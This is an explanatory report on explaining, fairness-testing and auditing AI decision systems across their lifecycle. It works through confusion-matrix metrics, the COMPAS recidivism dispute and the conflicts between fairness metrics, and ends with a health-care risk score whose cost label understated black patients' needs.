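# Documenting Explanations of AI Behaviour and Testing AI Systems for Bias and Fairness Across the Lifecycle

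## What explanations, fairness tests and audits are

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make decisions about people or to inform the staff who make them. A system may score a loan application, rank job applicants or select benefit claims for review. Most such systems contain a model, which is software whose rules developers fitted to records of past cases instead of writing them by hand. Reading the source code is therefore not enough to establish how the system will treat a given applicant, or whether it treats women and men alike.

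Explanations, fairness tests and audits are the main ways of finding out how an AI system behaves and whether it is biased. An explanation gives reasons for what a system did. A fairness test compares how the system treats different groups of people. An audit examines the system against stated criteria, using evidence that a second examiner could check, and may draw on both explanations and fairness tests.

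The label is the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict, such as whether a past borrower repaid. Inputs are the facts about a person that the model uses to make its prediction. A protected group consists of people who share a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts discrimination. A proxy is an input that correlates with such a characteristic, as a postcode may correlate with ethnicity. Deleting race or sex from the data does not fully remove that information, because proxies among the remaining inputs still encode it indirectly (Ferrara, 2026, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*).

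### Stages of the lifecycle

The lifecycle of an AI system runs from the choice of what to predict, through data, training, testing and a pilot, to use, monitoring and retirement. There is no standard list of stages. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, uses eight stages in its fairness guidance and describes them as indicative (ICO, 2023). The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI system lifecycle*, part of an Australian government standard, also has eight stages but divides the lifecycle differently. In practice, developers move back and forth between stages. For example, they may return to the data after a bad test result.

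Separating the stages matters because similar biases can have different causes. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the example of an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She improves its performance on women by adding more pictures of them, because the original data had too few. A colleague whose hiring model rates women as less suitable then adds more records of women, but this doesn't help because the model's labels are ratings by human assessors, and the new ratings carry the same prejudice as the old ones.

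Bias can enter before anyone collects data. An employer cannot directly observe who will be a good employee, so it has to predict something on record, such as sales or performance reviews. Developers of crime prediction tools often use arrests as a stand-in for crime, and where officers patrol one community more heavily, arrest figures can exaggerate its share of crime. At this stage, developers need only a short record of what the model is trained to predict, what that stands for, and why they believe the link holds equally well in every group. The ICO also advises organisations to write down which fairness metric they have chosen and why. Timing matters because a team that picks its metric after seeing the results can often find one that its model passes.

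Data collection also leaves gaps. A dataset gathered through a smartphone app will under-represent older and poorer people, and a lender never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Even a perfectly representative sample can cause harm if it reflects past unfairness, or if a group is so small that the model has few examples of it. Useful documentation records who collected the data, when and how, which groups it covers, and what criteria people used to assign the labels.

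Developers then clean the data and turn it into inputs. The ICO gives the example of a lending model that relies on correct capitalisation in the application form, and so may penalise people with dyslexia. Checking inputs for links to protected characteristics is called proxy analysis. Merging categories can also cause harm, for instance when a single "Christian" category hides differences between Catholic, Protestant and Orthodox applicants. The ICO wants teams to record any decision to leave out an input because it could lead to discrimination. Otherwise, a later developer who does not know why the input is missing may well put it back.

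During training, developers risk fitting one model to groups for which the same input means different things. Suresh and Guttag give the example of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes, whose levels differ in complex ways across ethnic groups and between the sexes. A single model of diabetic complications may therefore not work well for any group, even if the data include equal numbers from each. Developers also weigh accuracy against a fairness metric during training, and a useful record covers the versions they rejected as well as the one they kept.

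Testing measures performance on cases held back from training. A face recognition system with an overall error rate of 10% may do far worse on a minority group, so testers need results for each group. They also need results for combinations such as black women, because comparing by race alone or by sex alone can miss how the system treats them. Test data that is old or comes from a different population can also give misleading results. The record should give the results for each group and the number of people each figure is based on.

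A pilot runs the system on real cases at a small scale and is the first chance to watch staff work with it. Staff may follow the system's scores too readily, or overrule them more often for some groups than others, and testing the model alone would not reveal either problem. Neither the British nor the Australian list includes a pilot as a separate stage, though the ICO suggests testing with users before and during deployment.

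Once the system is in general use, the population it is used on may drift away from the one in the training data. An organisation may also use a score for a purpose its developers never tested, as when courts use a prediction of reoffending to help set sentence lengths. Some records can only be collected at this stage. The ICO mentions cases where a human reviewer overrides the system, challenges people bring on grounds of fairness, and errors over time.

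Retiring a system introduces little new bias but can destroy evidence. The organisation may have to erase personal data that someone contesting an old decision may need. The ICO advises planning the shutdown at the design stage and making it independently verifiable. Templates exist for many of the records described so far, including model cards and the "bias profile" central to a 2024 standard from the engineering association IEEE.

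### Reading error rates from a table of counts

A fairness test starts with counting. *Group Fairness Metrics*, an online teaching text, uses an invented set of job applicants and a model that predicts which of them the employer hired. The rates it gives for the 444 women in the test data correspond to these counts:

| Women | Hired | Not hired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts hired | 51 | 15 | 66 |
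| Model predicts not hired | 18 | 360 | 378 |
| Total | 69 | 375 | 444 |

A table that compares predictions with recorded outcomes in this way is called a confusion matrix. The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome. Here it is 15.5% for women (69 of 444) and 22.6% for the 654 men. If the employer uses the model to recommend applicants, four more rates can be calculated from the counts.

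- The selection rate is the share of the group that the model recommends: 66 of 444, or 14.9%. For men it is 22.6%.
- The false positive rate is the share wrongly recommended among people without the outcome: 15 of 375, or 4.0%. For men it is 5.5%.
- The false negative rate is the share that the model misses among people with the outcome: 18 of 69, or 26.1%. For men it is 18.9%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of recommended people who have the outcome: 51 of 66, or 77.3%. For men it is 81.1%.

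Error rates are easy to confuse because their denominators differ. The same 15 mistaken recommendations are 4% of the women the employer did not hire and 23% of the women the model recommended. Which error does the harm depends on the use. In hiring, a false negative can keep a qualified person from getting a job, while in a search for benefit fraud, a false positive puts an honest claimant under investigation. Fairness metrics differ in which of these rates must match across groups, and when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model generally cannot satisfy all the metrics.

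Every rate in the list except the selection rate also depends on the label. If the employer wrongly turned down a good candidate, and the model would have done the same, she is counted among the 360 apparently correct rejections, and no calculation from the table can reveal the mistake.

Small groups pose another problem, because a single applicant can noticeably change their error rates. In this data, only 14 non-binary applicants are labelled "hired", and the model missed five of them, a false negative rate of 35.7%. If it had missed four, the rate would have been 28.6%. Ferrara therefore argues that auditors should use statistical tests that account for group size, rather than only comparing one figure with a fixed threshold.

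### Explanations and the people who need them

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an explanation broadly as evidence or reasoning about a system's output or the process behind it. An explanation can meet this definition and be clear, yet still be false, so the report treats an explanation's accuracy as a separate property, distinct also from the accuracy of the decision. For example, a lender's model may wrongly refuse a reliable borrower while the explanation correctly attributes the score to a short credit history. The model may also rightly refuse an unreliable borrower for reasons very different from those stated. Faithfulness commonly means how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output.

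Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as the refusal of a particular loan, while a global explanation covers the behaviour of the model as a whole. Knowing that income is the most important input across all of a lender's applicants, for example, would not help someone who was refused because of a missed payment.

Some models, such as a short decision tree or a scoring formula with a weight for each input, are simple enough for a person to read. The formula's weights describe the whole model, so anyone who enters an applicant's figures can see where her score came from. For models too complex to read, developers or auditors use separate software to explain outputs after the fact, which researchers call post-hoc explanation. One type, feature attribution, assigns each input a share of the responsibility for one output. Another, counterfactual explanation,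 states what would have had to differ for the decision to change, such as an income £2,000 higher. These methods can often work just by querying the model, but they describe it from the outside and may get it wrong.

Researchers disagree about whether choosing a readable model means giving up accuracy. Phillips and colleagues report that some see a trade-off, while the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that in many cases a readable model does just as well.

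Whether an explanation is useful depends on who receives it. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four audiences. People affected by a decision, such as patients or bank customers, usually have little technical knowledge and want to understand the decision and perhaps contest it. Operators, such as doctors or bankers who work with the output, know the field and need something they can act on quickly. Local explanations suit both groups. Regulators, auditors and compliance officers need an account of the whole model because they have to judge whether the system is fair and lawful in general. Developers also need an account of the whole model, but in far more technical detail, so that they can find faults.

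These needs conflict. Phillips and colleagues observe that a detailed explanation can be accurate but of little use to a lay reader, and that a brief, clear one can leave much out. Brevity also lets an organisation omit inconvenient details, which is one argument for letting an auditor see more than the customer does.

### Kinds of audit and of access

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, describe auditing as systematic evaluation, often against criteria set in advance. Papers define types of auditor differently. Cen and Alur reserve "third-party" for auditors whom the organisation has not hired. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) applies the term to ostensibly independent parties engaged specifically for the audit, and notes that an auditor on the company's payroll may not count as external.

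The terms "internal", "commissioned" and "independent" audit are plainer and avoid the problem. In an internal audit, an organisation's own staff examine its system. In a commissioned audit, the organisation pays an outsider to examine the system, under a contract that typically sets the scope. In an independent audit, the examiner has no such contract and may be a regulator, journalist, academic or campaign group.

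*Pragmatic auditing* (2024) treats the auditor's level of access as a second, separate dimension. With query-only (black-box) access, the auditor chooses inputs and observes the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's internals, including its weights, the numbers set by training. Cen and Alur liken query-only access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and inspecting every component. An auditor may also have intermediate access, such as seeing the numerical score behind a yes-or-no answer. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, add that the auditor's number of queries and computing power are also resources, and may sometimes substitute for deeper access.

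Cen and Alur argue that query access is the minimum for a meaningful audit. Training data can raise suspicions, but developers could build many different models from the same data, so an auditor needs the finished model to see how applicants will fare. Queries also let an auditor try hypothetical cases before the system goes into use. They cannot reveal why the developers built the system as they did, which matters where intent is legally relevant. They also don't cover how staff act on the output, unless the auditor studies the staff too.

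### What counts as effective and as auditable

Goyal and colleagues note the lack of a clear standard for an effective audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) requires an outcome, such as pass or fail, on which others can act. The rest of this report uses a stricter definition, under which a test, explanation or audit is effective if it finds real problems and changes what people do. A bank that measures a gap between groups and files the report away does not meet this standard, nor does an employer that rebuilds its model over a chance result among 14 applicants. The change that follows an explanation may be small, such as an applicant correcting an error in her credit file.

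Auditable means that someone else can reproduce or refute a result. An auditable system can still be unfair. Auditability is harder to achieve for AI than for ordinary software, because the code determines only part of what an AI system does. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, treats behaviour as the joint product of the code, the data, the definitions of the inputs, the trained model, any written prompts and the computing environment. To reproduce a past result, an examiner needs the version of each that was in use at the time. To reproduce a fairness test, the examiner also needs to know which cases the tester included, how she assigned people to groups, and what cut-off turned scores into decisions. An outsider who has only the final percentages cannot check them.

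## COMPAS: the standard fairness metrics and why they conflict

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a score that US courts and jails use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, its developer, replied that a high score meant much the same for black and white defendants. The two sides disagreed mainly about which numbers should be equal for the two groups. Researchers soon proved that no imperfect score could have satisfied both sides for these defendants.

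### What ProPublica measured and how Northpointe replied

Northpointe calculated its scores from 137 questions, which defendants answered or staff filled in from records. It gave ProPublica a rough outline of the formula but kept the exact calculations secret. The reporters also had no query access to the model, so they worked from scores it had already produced and from what happened to the defendants afterwards.

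For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had scored in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release. They matched people to criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated any score above 4, which Northpointe labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The table gives their counts for black and white defendants with two years of records, and the rates calculated from those counts.

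| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Selection rate | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

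Both kinds of error worked against black defendants. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. Among people who did have a new arrest, it had failed to flag white defendants far more often than black defendants.

Northpointe's reply rested on the last row. Of the people COMPAS flagged, about six in ten had a new arrest, whatever their race. Other critics of ProPublica argued that the right test was whether each score corresponded to the same rearrest rate in both groups, and found that it did. Some also thought the cut-off of 4 was too low. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reanalysed the data and confirmed the figures cited by COMPAS's defenders, but found that the gap in error rates persisted at a cut-off of 7. Differences in criminal history did not fully explain the gap either. Among defendants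 with no new arrest, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior record and the severity of the charge.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had misapplied the cut-off for screening dates, which left too many reoffenders in its dataset. Correcting the error lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The error distorted the predictive values but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, because each of those rates is calculated only among people with the same outcome. An outsider could find the mistake because ProPublica had published its data. This section uses the uncorrected figures, as does most of the later research.

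### The metrics and whom they protect

In the formulas below, Y = 1 means a person has the outcome (here, a new arrest), Ŷ = 1 means the tool flags the person, S is the score, and A is the group, either a or b. The vertical bar means "given", so P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the probability that the tool flags someone in group a.

- Demographic parity requires equal selection rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).
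- Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), both for y = 0 and for y = 1.
- Equal opportunity requires only the y = 1 half of equalized odds, which means equal false negative rates. The y = 0 half on its own, equal false positive rates, goes by the name of predictive equality.
- Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b).
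- Calibration requires that each score correspond to the same frequency of the outcome in both groups: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b), for every score s.

Demographic parity is the only one of these metrics that ignores the label, so it can reveal a gap that would seem justified if prejudiced records were trusted. Chouldechova considers it well suited to hiring and admissions, but hard to justify for predicting crime. US hiring uses a looser version, the impact ratio. Demographic parity protects groups but offers individuals very little, because it doesn't restrict whom the tool picks within each group. An employer who selected the same proportion of men and women would pass, even if it chose the men carefully and the women at random.

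Equalized odds protects people from bearing more of the tool's mistakes because of their group. A defendant who will not reoffend should be equally likely to be flagged whether black or white. One objection is that error rates also depend on who else is in the group. Suppose a group contains 500 people who will not reoffend and the tool flags 150 of them, a false positive rate of 30%. If the police start arresting another 500 people who pose almost no risk, and the tool correctly rates them all as low risk, the rate halves to 15%, even though nobody in the original group is better off. A gap in error rates is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself prove that the tool is at fault.

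Equal opportunity suits cases where Y = 1 stands for merit or need, such as a qualified applicant or a sick patient, and a miss deprives the person of something. With COMPAS, a miss benefits the defendant. Predictive equality, unlike equal opportunity, protects people whom the tool wrongly flags.

Predictive parity and calibration mostly serve whoever has to act on the output. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that if the same score meant a 70% risk for one group and 50% for another, a judge would have an incentive to treat people with that score differently by race. Calibration is a weak safeguard for individuals, though. A tool that scored every member of a group at the group's base rate would be perfectly calibrated, but a careful person in a high-risk group would get the same high score as everyone else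 in it.

A calibrated score can also fail predictive parity. Suppose that in both groups, every flagged person has a score that means either a 60% or a 90% risk of reoffending. If the flagged members of one group are split evenly between the two scores, 75% of them will reoffend. If nine in ten of the other group's flagged members have the lower score, 63% of them will.

Two further definitions concern individuals. Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness, which requires that similar people receive similar treatment. Someone must first define "similar" for the task, and prejudice can enter that definition too. Counterfactual fairness requires that the prediction for a person would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Formally, f(X(a)) = f(X(b)), where f is the model and X(a) stands for the inputs the person would have had as a member of group a.

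Changing the entry for race in a file and rerunning the model does not test this fully, because a different race might also have changed the person's address, schooling and arrest record. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, illustrate the difficulty with Bob, an invented black defendant. It is unclear, and impossible to observe, whether a white Bob would have been born to white parents, whether those parents would also have been born to white parents, and whether he would have grown up in the same neighbourhood.

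### Why the metrics conflict

Chouldechova's proof uses only the table of counts. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people have the outcome. The tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them, where FNR is the false negative rate, so there are (1 − FNR) × pN true positives.

For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

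FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, every term on the right is equal except p/(1 − p), the odds of the outcome. Their false positive rates must then differ by the same ratio as the odds.

For example, a tool could have a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people each, with base rates of 50% and 30%.

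| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| True positives (70% of them) | 350 | 210 |
| People flagged | 500 | 300 |
| False positives (30% of those flagged) | 150 | 90 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

The tool's developer could truthfully say that a flag is equally reliable in both groups and that the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each, while a critic could point out, also truthfully, that people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

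In the COMPAS data, the odds of a new arrest were 1.63 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, and the false positive rate was 1.91 times as high. The difference in odds explains part of the gap in false positive rates. The rest arises because COMPAS also caught a larger share of black reoffenders, although its slightly higher PPV for black defendants partly offset this. Unequal base rates therefore made some imbalance unavoidable, but they did not determine its size or which metrics it affected. Chouldechova calculates that if PPV were held at the white group's level, equal false positive rates would require COMPAS to miss around 70% of black reoffenders. At least in some cases, Chouldechova prefers to let predictive values differ and equalise both error rates, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. With separate cut-offs, two defendants with the same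 score could receive different labels because of their race.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. Their first condition is that scores must be calibrated within each group, so that 60% of the people in each group given a score of 0.6 have the outcome. The other two are that the average score must be the same in both groups for people without the outcome, and the same in both groups for people with it. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the inputs allow perfect prediction.

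Their proof is also short. If the scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Then, per person in the group,

(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. With base rates of 50% and 30%, x must equal both 1 − y and (3/7)(1 − y). This is possible only if y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and have other solutions, including the useless one of giving everyone the same score.

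The theorem holds for scores from any source, so replacing COMPAS with a judge's own estimates would not avoid it. Calibration also conflicts with demographic parity when groups have different base rates, because each group's average calibrated score equals its base rate, and demographic parity requires those averages to be equal.

### Can looser requirements avoid the conflict?

One way to avoid the conflict is to keep calibration and equalise only one kind of error. *On Fairness and Calibration*, by Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, showed that this is sometimes possible. But if nobody can improve the predictions for the group with more errors, the only option is to make the predictions for the other group worse.

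Their method does so by randomly withholding information. It defines a group's false positive rate as the average score of people in the group without the outcome. Suppose this rate is 0.30 in one group and 0.20 in another, whose base rate is 40%. Giving everyone in the second group a score of 0.40 would raise its rate to 0.40. Giving that score to a random half of the group raises the rate to 0.30, which matches the first group and keeps the scores calibrated. The method would then ignore the individual records of everyone in that half.

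The method failed on the COMPAS data. Matching white defendants' false positive rate to that of black defendants would have required scores for white defendants that were less informative than giving each of them the white base rate. In a test on income data, equalising the false negative rates of women and men widened the gap in their false positive rates. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to try to achieve both. For COMPAS, they think the most useful change would be better data or inputs for black defendants.

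Another way to resolve the conflict is to accept small differences between groups. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that practitioners rarely need exact equality. They counted the arithmetically possible combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV, and found many when they allowed gaps of up to five percentage points and the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

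The COMPAS base rates, 12 points apart, fall within that range. For example, a tool could have a PPV of 65% for black defendants and 60% for white defendants, and false negative rates of 50% and 45%. Chouldechova's formula then gives false positive rates of 28.5% and 23.8%. All three gaps would be five points or less, compared with about 20 points for both error rates in COMPAS. However, the tool would miss half of black reoffenders, while COMPAS missed 28%.

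This doesn't contradict the theorem, which rules out exact equality and, as the tolerance shrinks towards zero, near equality too. Whether five points is small depends on the use. With 100,000 innocent people in each group, a five-point gap means 5,000 more wrongful flags in one group than the other.

Bell and colleagues also looked for such solutions in five real datasets. In US employment data, where the base rates of racial groups were at most about eight points apart, solutions existed for lists of any length. For a German exam in Ukraine, with an 18-point gap between rural and urban pupils and a low overall base rate, there were none. However, the search used the true outcomes to choose whom to put on the list, so even where a suitable list exists, a model that has to predict those outcomes may not produce one. Dividing people by race and sex together usually widens the gaps in base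 rates and leaves fewer solutions.

Defrance and De Bie (2025), in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, instead asked which metrics can be exactly satisfied together when base rates differ. They considered seven metrics: demographic parity, equal opportunity, predictive equality, predictive parity, equal accuracy, an equal ratio of false negatives to false positives, and an equal share of mistakes among the people not flagged. Any two can hold together, but only five of the 35 possible sets of three can, and no set of four can. Twelve combinations are maximal, meaning that no further metric can be added to them.

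Some of these combinations have little practical value. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality can hold together only if the predictions are unrelated to the outcome, as in a lottery. The worked example above satisfies another of the five sets of three, because its two groups have equal false negative rates, equal PPVs and the same ratio of false negatives to false positives (150 to 150 and 90 to 90). Its false positive rates are still 30% and 12.9%, so satisfying more metrics does not necessarily protect the people who most need protection.

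### Rearrest is a biased measure of reoffending

ProPublica and Northpointe both judged COMPAS by new arrests, but arrests are only a partial record of crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures from 2015 showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many people counted as not reoffending may therefore have reoffended without getting caught. If the chance of getting caught differs by race, every metric that uses arrests to measure reoffending may mislead, including calibration.

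Suppose that 600 people in each of two groups of 1,000 reoffend. The police arrest 500 of those in the first group and 300 in the second. The recorded base rates are 50% and 30%, as in the worked example, although the groups behave identically. In that case the conflict between the metrics comes from policing. A tool calibrated to arrests would overstate the difference between the groups, and its developer could present the calibration as evidence of fairness. The COMPAS data can't show how much of the 12-point gap in base rates arose in this way. (The next section describes a health-care tool whose label went wrong, where researchers had other records to compare it with.)

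Anthis and Veitch address this problem by taking counterfactual fairness as the goal and asking which group metric is equivalent to it, given how the data came about. They describe three situations.

- Measurement error: group membership affects whether the label is recorded correctly but not the true outcome, as when biased policing affects who gets arrested but not who offends. Counterfactual fairness then amounts to demographic parity.
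- Selection on the label: both group membership and the outcome affect who gets into the dataset. For example, sick people and richer people may both be more likely to have laboratory tests. The matching metric is equalized odds.
- Selection on the inputs: group membership and the inputs affect who gets into the dataset, as when a bank has data only on people who chose to be its customers. The matching metric is calibration.

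This turns part of the argument over values into a question of fact. For COMPAS, Chouldechova sets demographic parity aside as hard to justify for predicting crime, yet Anthis and Veitch use reoffending as their example of measurement error, where demographic parity is the right test. They differ in what they assume about crime. Anthis and Veitch's result requires that race have no effect on actual offending, and that any link between race and the label come from the way the data arose. If poverty or past discrimination also affects offending, the equivalence no longer holds. Arrest data alone cannot show whether these assumptions are true, so an organisation that relies on this argument should document its assumptions and the evidence for them.

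### Fairness and accuracy

The conflict between fairness metrics is separate from the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The conflict follows from arithmetic, although a perfectly accurate model would have equal error rates and equal predictive values across groups. The trade-off concerns how many more mistakes a model makes when its developers impose a fairness metric. On the training data, a fairness requirement can never improve the best achievable accuracy, because it only rules out some of the possible models. How much it reduces accuracy varies from case to case.

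When base rates differ, demographic parity makes some errors unavoidable. If the base rates are 50% and 30%, even a tool that knew every outcome would have to misclassify people in at least one group to select both groups at equal rates. Equalized odds doesn't make errors unavoidable, since a perfect tool would satisfy it. With weak predictors, however, satisfying it can still add many errors, as Chouldechova's calculation and the failure of Pleiss and colleagues' method on COMPAS suggest.

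Other evidence is more encouraging. Bell and colleagues cite work by Rodolfa and colleagues, who equalised false negative rates in four public policy problems without lowering PPV. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the trade-off was negligible because the agencies could help only a fixed number of people, so only the top of the ranking mattered. Bell and colleagues also cite a method by Celis and colleagues that came close to perfect fairness with a small loss of accuracy. These results suggest that developers should measure the trade-off in their own case before accepting it as a reason not to close a gap between groups.

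Measured accuracy can be misleading when the labels are wrong. Anthis and Veitch took a standard income dataset, added an artificial protected group, and introduced measurement error for that group. When they tested on the biased data, an ordinary model was 82.8% accurate and a counterfactually fair one 77.0%. On the data without the added error, the fair model did better, at 82.0% against 80.3%. When they instead introduced bias through selection on the inputs, the two models were almost equally accurate on both the biased and unbiased data. The experiment shows that an apparent loss of almost six points in accuracy can result from the biased labels used to measure it, but because the researchers created the biases themselves, it doesn't show how often this happens in real data.

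### Choosing a metric from the harm of each error

Defrance and De Bie regard the choice of metric as an ethical decision that should not depend on which one reduces accuracy least, though a large loss may rule some out. A sensible first step is to ask what happens to people the tool misclassifies. If a flag brings a penalty, the people to protect are those wrongly flagged, so the metric should compare false positives. Amsterdam, for instance, chose a metric based on false positives for a model that selected welfare applications for investigation.

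Chouldechova shows that if a flag adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average extra penalty for people in a group who would not reoffend is that amount multiplied by the group's false positive rate. With ProPublica's figures, a rule that added one year for each flag would add, on average, 78 more days to the sentences of black defendants who would not reoffend than to those of white defendants who would not reoffend.

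If a flag brings help, the harm falls on people the tool misses, so false negative rates matter most. The same kind of score can help or harm the people it flags. US federal courts use a risk score called the PCRA to decide who gets more support after conviction, so a high score may be a benefit.

When false positives and false negatives both do harm, developers can weight them. In a test on heart disease, Pleiss and colleagues counted a missed diagnosis as three times as bad as a false alarm, because delayed treatment is worse than an unnecessary examination. Both harms fall on the patient, which makes them easier to compare. For criminal justice, Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. These harms fall on different people. A missed reoffender may injure a future victim, while a false positive may keep a harmless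 defendant in jail. Readers can't see from a single weight how one person's harm was balanced against another's, so whoever sets the weight should explain it publicly.

For pretrial detention, this reasoning supports using equal false positive rates as the main metric. Judges who see the scores also need to know what each score means for each group, so a developer should publish calibration results even when it prioritises error rates. For hiring, false negative rates are the natural choice if the label is trustworthy, but selection rates are safer if the label records past managers' prejudices.

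Bell and colleagues describe a school that predicts which pupils will fail so that it can offer them tutoring. The school may want to select equal shares of privileged and underprivileged pupils without missing a larger share of those in need in either group. It can do both. With two groups of 1,000 pupils and base rates of 50% and 30%, the school could offer 500 places to each group and reach every pupil in need, but 200 pupils in the second group would get tutoring they did not need. If the tool were used to decide whom to detain, 200 people would be jailed without good reason.

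## A health-care risk score: bias from the choice of what to predict

A commercial health-care score studied in 2019 predicted how much each patient would cost, and US health systems treated it as a measure of how much care the patient needed. Unlike the researchers who studied COMPAS, those who studied this score could check its label, cost, against a second record, because they had medical records from one hospital showing how ill the same patients were.

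### Comparing patients with the same score

Hospitals used the score to fill places in "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs a dedicated team of nurses and extra primary care appointments. The places are expensive, so hospitals want to offer them to the patients who will benefit most, and they assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

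In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. All the patients had insurance; 6,079 identified as black and 43,539 as white. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile of the score forward for the programme. It asked the doctors of those above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

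The researchers tested whether black and white patients with the same score were equally ill:

E[H | R, black] = E[H | R, white]

Here R is the score, H is the patient's health in the year the score was meant to predict, and E is the average. This is a calibration test with health in place of the label. The main measure of health was the number of active chronic conditions.

At the 97th percentile, black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Test results also showed that, at equal scores, black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The gap in HbA1c, the blood measure used for diabetes, was 0.6 percentage points, which the researchers associate with a 30% difference in death rates.

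To estimate how many places this affected, they ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which no model can know in advance, so the increase measures the bias and is not a forecast of what a better model would achieve.

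A check for demographic parity, which compares selection rates, would have missed the problem and might have suggested that the score favoured black patients. They made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of the group above the cut-off, so the score selected roughly 4.5% of black patients and 2.8% of white patients. But black patients were also much sicker, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2 for white patients, and their higher selection rate did not fully reflect that difference.

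### Why the score passed a test against its own label

The model's inputs came from a year of insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

Health spending depends on both how ill people are and whether they get treatment. Care for black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than for white patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, lack of time for appointments because of work or child care, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat black patients. They cite a trial in which black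 patients randomly assigned to a black doctor took up more preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

An invented example shows how lower spending leads to a lower score. Suppose that a hospital spends $2,500 a year per condition on white patients and $2,000 on black patients. A white patient with four conditions and a black patient with five will each cost $10,000. A model that predicts cost perfectly gives them the same score, although the black patient is sicker. If the cut-off is $10,000, a white patient qualifies with four conditions, but a black patient needs five.

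Testing this model against actual costs would reveal no problem, because both patients cost exactly what it predicted. The real score passed the same test. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because the score would have reproduced the gap in spending more exactly.

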